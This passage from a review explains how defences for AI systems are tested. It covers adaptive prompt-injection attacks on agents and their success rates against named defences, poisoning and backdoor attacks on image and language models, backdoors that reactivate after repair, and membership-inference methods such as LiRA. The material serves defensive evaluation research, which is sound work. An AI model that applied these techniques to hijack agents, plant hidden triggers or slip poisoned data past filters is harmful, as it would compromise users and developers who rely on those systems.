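- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request. If the model makes any of the same tool calls, MELON concludes that they came from instructions in the untrusted text.

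Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and using those to write new ones. The first family uses gradients, and the second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding those that score well. In the third, a search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on the target's responses. The fourth relies on human attackers. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and combined search with human attackers against all eight defences they tested on AgentDojo.

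The table gives results for the search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. An adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one query succeeded.

| Defence | Underlying model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
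| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |

The 2% for MetaSecAlign comes from its developers, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a static attack of their own choice.

The most striking contrast is for Spotlighting, where static attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and adaptive attacks over 95%. But Spotlighting contributed little to the 1% figure, which comes from a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting was barely better than no defence even under the static attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any added defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether a defence worked.

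PIGuard resisted attack best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios. It also stopped the agent from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks the agent could complete without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether filters would keep their modest advantage once they were adjusted to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with a full description of MELON, which it used to find attacks that behaved differently in the defence's hidden second run.

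Reinforcement learning did as well against other defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which are both meant to stop jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

These percentages cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the tasks and underlying models differed. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome these defences too, but they have not shown it. They did not test defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks would have failed automatically. Such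 defences suit only some tasks, since the right action often depends on what an e-mail or web page contains.

### Human red-teaming as a measurement

Nasr and colleagues used human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. Their online contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and revise their attacks. They beat every challenge, even though the organisers did not tell them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

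In 29 scenarios, the human participants and the automated search attacked the same model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The results are good evidence that the search missed attacks that exist, but weak evidence that a typical person is better at finding them than the search.

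The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. In the contest's Spotlighting challenge, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the defence and 28.8% without it. These figures don't show that Spotlighting made the model weaker, because participants differed in skill, chose how much effort to spend on each challenge, and could submit variations of an attack that already worked.

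A later contest used the same approach on a much larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used ordinary tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

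Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. A model with a 0.5% rate per attempt is therefore still vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying. In separate automated tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

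Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since participants could read the preceding conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. That knowledge does make attacks easier than usual, but the contest measured only the attacks its participants found, so a more skilful group could do better. The threat model also excluded multi-turn attacks and successful attacks that the user would notice, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

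Successful attacks from a contest can become a new static test set. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from this contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This shows progress against those attacks but doesn't show whether the models resist new ones.

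### PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a test bed in which researchers can combine attacks, defences and tasks without rewriting the code for each combination. Most of the tasks it includes involve answering questions about a document, summarising it or completing code. The attacker adds text to the document to make the model, for example, insert a phishing link or falsely report that a service has failed.

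The adaptive attack in PIArena first rewrites an injection in ten different styles. If none works, it revises them, making the text less conspicuous if the defence detected it and more insistent if the model did not follow it. A small language model does the rewriting, and the attacker only needs to be able to query the defended system. The table gives averages over 13 datasets with Qwen3-4B as the target. The last column averages scores on ordinary tasks, which are measured differently across datasets.

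| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Task score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

SecAlign++, a training defence, did protect against this attacker but made the model substantially less useful. Attention Tracker let almost no attacks through, but mainly because it rejected so many documents, including harmless ones. Geng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and found it was right in 98 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

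Another attack put false information, but no instructions, in documents that the model used to answer factual questions. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time, and PIGuard made no difference. SecAlign++ reduced the rate only to 58%. These defences look for signs of injected instructions and cannot check whether a statement in a document is true.

PIArena also works with agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, but Geng and colleagues ran only static attacks on them. Their adaptive results therefore cover text tasks but not agents with tools. *PIArena* and AgentDojo both concern text, whereas some agents browse the web by looking at pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences of such agents against visible instructions that conceal their purpose and are refined separately for each defence. It does not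 test subtle changes to individual pixels, the kind of attack that image classifiers face.

### A trained defence that held up

RETA, a training defence from June 2026, teaches the model to check before each action whether that action follows from the user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B, with no single attack reaching 10%. On Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% before the training.

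The attacks may have been weak. He and colleagues tested 40 scenarios per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, yet the six attacks succeeded against undefended Qwen3-4B only 32.1% of the time on average. Even the search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' method succeeded only 57.5% of the time. With MetaSecAlign's training, the six attacks' average success rate on this model was 12.5%, although Nasr and colleagues' original search had succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign on a larger model. The two figures come from different models and are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to try stronger attacks before crediting RETA with the whole improvement. The threat model also excluded attacks spread over several sessions and attackers with access to the model's gradients.

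### Filters and rules outside the model

Another approach uses ordinary program code to limit the damage if an attacker fools the model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract the secrets. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and built on the most successful ones. One defence, output filtering, blocked any response that contained passages from the hidden instructions.

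After 25 rounds, most of the defences still looked fairly strong. In longer tests, the five that did not check the output all gave way, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. Output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, either alone or with all the other defences added. (Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the published total may be for each version.)

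The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches. A secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter could pass the filter and still count as no leak. The same scores guided the attacker's search, so they did little to steer it towards such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses them. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a filter of this kind reliably stops verbatim copies. It did not cover multi-turn conversations, instructions hidden in documents or harmful actions by agents. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

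Progent, another defence of this type, checks each tool call against a set of rules before the agent can carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues tested it in June 2026 on three of AgentDojo's four domains, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. All three figures are averages of three runs.

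Choosing the more successful of the two attacks for each domain gives an average success rate of about 4.8%, and choosing scenario by scenario could raise it further. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that trying to make their attack look harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to about 26%.

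The test used a single attack template, written by hand, and no gradient attack. It also left out attacks that use only tool calls the rules already allow, which may be the most promising kind. Checks on actions cannot stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary, and they work poorly on tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on the contents of an e-mail. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds tools of this kind, conclude only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat.

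### Attacks by teams of agents

By November 2026, attackers had become much stronger. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test with 100 artificial scenarios. In each scenario, up to eight teams of two agents tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The agents shared notes, studied one another's best attempts and could make 320 queries between them.

Gemini 4 Argon, used as the attacker, succeeded in 90% to 99% of scenarios against six of the seven target models. The seventh target, Gemini 4 Argon itself, resisted 66% of the attacks, or 87% if the attackers stopped after 150 queries. Three weaker Gemini models, also given 150 queries, had almost no success against it, so a developer who had tested it only with the previous generation of attackers would have found it almost perfectly robust.

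Attackers also did better when they could learn from earlier scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies, succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. When it could save the ideas behind successful attacks and reuse them later, it succeeded in 95%. Tests that reset the attacker's memory before each scenario leave out this advantage, which a real attacker would have.

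Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without their usual protections, and scored only the model's first turn after it read the injected text. The attackers' goals were random and mostly harmless, such as recording a blood-pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. The researchers chose such goals because a model may refuse a harmful action without being good at ignoring injected instructions. They argue that a series of harmless-looking steps can still add up to an attack, but they did not test whether their agents could put one together.

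A smaller test on AgentDojo came closer to normal conditions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had resisted only 1% of the attacks in the artificial scenarios, ran with its outer protections on, and the attacks had harmful goals. A different attacking model, limited to 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The attacker, its query limit, its goals and the protections all changed at once, so this result does not show how much the protections contributed.

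## How are defences against poisoning and backdoors tested?

To test a defence against poisoning, researchers train a model on poisoned data, apply the defence, and measure how the model behaves. This takes far more computation than attacking a finished model, because changing the poison or the defence may require retraining from scratch. Most papers therefore cover only a few combinations of poison and defence, and whether a defence appears to work can depend on which combinations its developers chose.

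### Metrics for three kinds of poisoning

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Evaluators measure this damage as the drop in clean accuracy compared with a model trained in the same way without the poison. If the poison lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 94% to 81%, a defence that brings it back to 90% has recovered 9 of them.

Other attackers want to change the answer on one particular input, such as a single photograph that a face-recognition system should reject. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it can't be used to tell whether the attack worked. Each target gives only one yes-or-no result, so the tester has to repeat the experiment with many targets, each with its own poison and its own trained model, and report the share of runs in which the model gave the target the attacker's label. Three successful attacks in ten runs and thirty in a hundred both give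 30%, but the first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output:

ASR = (triggered inputs that give the attacker's output) ÷ (triggered inputs tested)

When measuring how often a backdoor attack succeeds, the tester should leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if these inputs were counted, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would show an attack success rate of 10%.

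Leaving them out does not help if the model already tends to make the error that the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also subtracts the success rate measured before the poisoned training. In one of its tests, the trigger is any text about AI, and the attacker wants the model to label its sentiment as negative. If a model wrongly labels 35% of such texts negative before the poisoning and 95% afterwards, the backdoor accounts for 60 percentage points.

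Backdoor tests also report clean accuracy, because an attacker wants the model to seem normal, but high clean accuracy does not show that a model is safe. Wu and colleagues built poisoned training data that also raised scores on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use the data. The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs.

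Another metric, near-trigger accuracy, is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how precise a backdoor is. A precise backdoor is harder to discover by accident.

### Scoring detection, filtering and removal

A defence can act before training by cleaning the data, during training by limiting what the network learns from suspicious examples, or after training by inspecting or repairing the finished model. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% proposed a defence that acts after training and 33% proposed one that acts during training. Fewer than 5% proposed one that acts before training or combines several stages. Someone who downloads a finished model can only defend it after training,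 but a company that trains its own models could act earlier.

Some defences only detect whether a model has a backdoor. Testing such a defence requires both clean and backdoored models, and the tester reports the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the clean models. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

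A filter discards suspicious training examples. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It discards 450 poisoned and 2,475 clean images and leaves 50 poisoned ones. The tester can't tell from the 90% detection rate whether those 50 are enough to plant the backdoor, and so has to train a new model on the filtered data and measure its attack success rate and clean accuracy.

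Removal defences repair a finished model, usually by training it further on clean data or by deleting suspicious neurons. The tester compares attack success and clean accuracy before and after the repair. Abad and colleagues found that 65% of the papers at AI conferences reported attack success but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. The tester should also apply the defence to a clean model, since most users will run it on models that nobody has attacked.

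### Fifteen defences under the same conditions

The survey covers papers from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five attacks that developers used most dated from 2021. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that developers almost never test against attackers who know the defence, but they counted about 58% of the papers as considering such an attacker. As with adversarial examples, considering an adaptive attacker does not guarantee that the attack was good.

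Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with about 15 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing. The table gives results for five of the defences on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network designs. The percentages in the column headings are the share of training data that was poisoned.

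| Defence | When it acts | Attack success, 1% | Attack success, 20% | Clean accuracy, 1% | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | After training | 0.1% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Metasift | Before training | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| NAD | After training | 33.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 20.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| BadExpert | After training | 73.9% | 98.7% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

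With 1% of the data poisoned, AIBD reduced attack success the most, but it left networks that misclassified 97% of ordinary images. BadExpert preserved accuracy but stopped few attacks. NAD and PDB were the most reasonable compromises, and both seem to do better with more poison. Part of that improvement may come from the averages at 20% leaving out Narcissus, a clean-label attack that many of the defences handled badly. Narcissus poisons only images of the target class, which make up just 1% of CIFAR-100, so it cannot be tested at 20%.

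The ranking did not carry over to other datasets, so a developer who had tested only on small images would have picked the wrong defence for large ones. On MNIST, PDB kept about 99% clean accuracy with attack success below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB did not finish within the time limit, and NAD severely reduced clean accuracy. Metasift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of 1% or less and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%.

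Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several of them. Their results are therefore a fair guide to how the defences perform as downloaded, but less so to what each could achieve. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy mostly stayed stable but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run is not enough to rank them.

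### Backdoors that survive removal

A successful repair stops the original trigger from working, but it may not remove what the network learned about the trigger. Two studies from 2024 found that much of this learning often remains.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They trained it for five more passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. Attack success, which had been very low after the repair, rose by about 82 percentage points for ANP, which deletes suspicious neurons, and by about 85 for FST, a form of retraining meant to shift the network's internal features.

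A few poisoned images might plant a new backdoor in any network, so Min and colleagues gave the same extra training to networks that had never had one. Attack success on these networks stayed low. It also stayed low when the extra training followed an idealised repair, in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, attack success was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the extra training. The fast relearning therefore points to remnants of the old backdoor.

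Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remnants inside the network. They identify the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger in the backdoored network. They then show triggered images to that network, to its repaired version and to a clean network, and compare the responses of those neurons layer by layer. Let s_R be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network in one layer, and s_C the similarity between the clean and the backdoored one, on a scale where identical responses score 1. The backdoor existence coefficient is

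BEC = average over layers of (s_R − s_C) ÷ (1 − s_C)

One coefficient measures how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired network. It is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. In each layer, s_C and s_R are the clean and repaired networks' similarity to the backdoored network, and the layer contributes (s_R − s_C) ÷ (1 − s_C). If s_C is 0.4 and s_R is 0.85, the layer contributes 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75. Many repaired networks had a high coefficient even though the trigger almost never worked. The coefficient is a research tool, because calculating it requires a clean version of the network, which somebody who has downloaded a suspicious model won't have.

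Zhu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use what remained of the backdoors after repair. Without changing the repaired networks, they searched for a small change to the trigger, of at most 0.05 per pixel value, that would make it work again. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any repair, this average was 98.26%.

| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
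|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |

A change of 0.05 is larger than the usual budget for adversarial examples and can fool a network that has no backdoor, so some of these successes may not depend on the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean networks. With full access, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 networks and 93.9% on repaired ones, so the old backdoor explains a gap of only about 9 points. With queries alone, the gap was 3 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the attack with full access succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones, which is much better evidence that part of the backdoor survived the repair.

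Min and colleagues had the same problem with an attack that adds a different change to each triggered image. Their first version also fooled clean networks, so they penalised changes that worked on a properly repaired network. The new version had little effect on clean networks but still raised attack success on repaired networks by an average of 66 points.

PAM, a defence from the same paper, pushes the network's weights further away from their backdoored values. After the retuning test, attack success averaged 4.6% on one CIFAR-10 network and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. PAM lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 2 percentage points.

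Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adopted these tests in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, measuring retuning, reactivation by queries and the existence coefficient alongside the usual metrics. They found that retuning models treated with three leading defences raised attack success above 80% in most cases. They also argue that PAM depends on a method for reconstructing the trigger that works badly when the backdoor uses much the same features as the ordinary task. In their tests, that method left attack success at 83% against one clean-label attack. Their own defence reduced average attack success over eight attacks to below 5%, and they report that it stays low after reactivation, but clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to about 85.6%.

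*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the weight change responsible for the backdoor remained after a repair, in models that process both images and text. Existing defences left at least 93% of it, and the team's own left at most 17%. The comparison favours the team's method, which works by deleting exactly that part of the weight change, but it helps to explain why the other repairs were shallow.

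Some defenders plant a harmless backdoor and then train the model to forget it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested this on a system that finds documents for an AI search agent. The defender's backdoor went from working 100% of the time to 0%, but the attacker's persisted, so removing a known backdoor is poor evidence that an unknown one is gone.

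### How much poison should a test use?

The threat model determines the range of poisoning rates to test. An outsider who can slip a few pages into a training set controls a tiny share of the data, but a dishonest company that trains the model itself can poison as much as it likes. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing high rates as well when the attacker trains the model. Unless a defence has a certificate against poisoning, the tester can only try some of the rates in that range.

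Researchers usually state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, most often 1% or 5%. But 1% is 500 images in CIFAR-10 and about 12,800 in ImageNet-1K, so the same percentage can describe very different attacks. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters more for language models.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

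The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A test that poisoned 0.1% of the text, as some earlier work did, would have used several hundred times as much poison as the attack needed.

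When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The result with 250 documents does not establish a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In some of their other tests, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) included the later training when testing a backdoor that affects a model acting as an agent. When 0.1% of the training documents were poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of the prompts. With 50,000 poisoned documents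 it did so on 0.8%, and with 2,500 on 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the trigger rarely worked even with 200 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but with a much higher threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a small model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether a backdoor took hold, so a defence tested on one run could appear to stop a backdoor that would have failed anyway.

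For some attacks the share does matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a hidden preference in a model and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is the same 40% share. Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the goal was to make a model answer in German whenever the user gave a particular name. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the model did so 58.7% of the time when 30% were poisoned, and never when all of them were. Presumably the model needs clean examples for contrast.

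A sound test therefore varies the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately, with several training runs at each setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) adds poisoned examples to the clean set instead of replacing clean ones, so the amount of clean data stays constant as the dose increases. The tester should also train a model without the defence at each setting. If the backdoor fails in that model too, its failure in the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the result for the undefended model.

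### Giving the defender the advantage

*Phantom Transfer* tests filters by giving the defender more information than any real defender would have. Draganov and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to general questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked like training data for a model that gives concise answers. They then trained other models, the students, on these answers and asked them 50 versions of questions such as what their favourite country was. The attack success rate is the share of replies that named the target.

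One of the two main filters looks for unusually frequent words, and the other uses a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to judge the examples. Each came in two versions. The basic version assumes a defender who knows that the data may be poisoned, but not how or why. The oracle version assumes one who knows the target, the method and the teacher model, and the oracle word filter can also compare the data with a clean copy produced by the same teacher. A third defence has GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer.

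The team checked that the filters worked on known attacks before testing them on its own. Both basic filters found 100% of the examples in a standard backdoor dataset, and the oracle judge found all the poison in four subtler datasets. Without this check, a failure on the team's own attack might only have meant that the filters were badly made.

Against Phantom Transfer, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as the basic filters wrongly flagged in clean data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the remaining examples. The first column of results shows a control in which the team discarded a random 10% of the examples.

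| Student and target | Random 10% removed | Oracle judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

Rewriting removed more than half of the effect in the last two rows. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the oracle judge but not for rewriting. Another defence, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, completely stopped one of four attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini.

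If a filter misses the poison even when the defender knows exactly what to look for, a real defender using the same filter will probably do no better. Success would have been much less informative, because a real defender wouldn't have known exactly what to look for.

The experiments also favoured the attacker. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, so a perfect filter would have had to discard the whole dataset. The attacker had also used GPT-5.1-mini to remove suspicious answers, and the oracle judge was the same model, so it was mostly rechecking answers it had already passed. This is a legitimate tactic for an attacker who knows the defence, but it means the low detection rate is partly a result of the experiment's design, and a different or stronger judge might find more. The team did not formally test human reviewers.

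Inspecting the trained model worked better in some cases. When Draganov and colleagues questioned students directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in 100% of the tests on students with the plain pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% for a clean model. They also built a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Direct questioning was much less likely to expose it, because the questions did not contain the trigger.

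## How are privacy defences tested with membership inference?

To test a privacy defence, researchers train a model with it and then try to work out which records were in the training data. As with poisoning, training takes most of the computation, because a careful test may need dozens or even thousands of models.

For years, researchers mostly reported attack accuracy, the share of records for which the attacker correctly guesses whether the record was in the training data. Two defences, MemGuard and adversarial regularisation, looked safe because their developers reported attack accuracies of 50.1% to 51.6%, barely above the 50% expected from blind guessing. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, attacked both with simple rules based on the classifier's scores and reached 58.6% to 74.2%. Adversarial regularisation also protected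 no better than early stopping, which ends training before the network fits its training data too closely.

Better attacks solved only part of the problem, because accuracy is itself a poor measure of privacy.

### Accuracy and confident identification

Membership inference is a choice between two hypotheses about a record: the training data contained it, or it did not. An attack gives the record a score and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold. Two rates describe the results:

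true positive rate (TPR) = members that the attack calls members ÷ members tested

false positive rate (FPR) = non-members that the attack calls members ÷ non-members tested

Raising the threshold usually lowers both rates. Accuracy combines them, and treats a missed member as no better or worse than a false accusation.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A exposes one person in a thousand.

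Real attacks show the same problem. One of the simplest attacks guesses that a record is a member if the model's loss on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time, but it could not reliably identify members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which it guessed were non-members.

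Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. Suppose a test covers 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack wrongly labels 25 non-members as members. If its TPR is 4%, it correctly identifies 1,000 members. Random guessing at the same FPR would identify only 25, because its TPR equals its FPR.

Some papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. AUC has much the same flaw as accuracy because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, where being labelled a member is almost no evidence of membership.

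### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold works badly because some images are easier to classify than others. A network may be confident about a typical photograph of a frog whether or not it trained on that photograph. If the photograph has the wrong label "truck", the network will probably be confident in that label only if it trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates separately for each record how much membership changes the model's answer:

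1. The attacker trains many shadow models, often 256, on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training data of half the models.
2. For each record, the attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it to a score, s = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, which the probabilities do not.
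3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. A second distribution, with μ_out and σ_out, describes the models trained without it.
4. The attacker obtains the target model's score s for the record and computes the likelihood ratio

   Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) ÷ N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

   where N(s; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at s.
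5. The attacker guesses "member" if Λ is above a threshold chosen to give the desired FPR.

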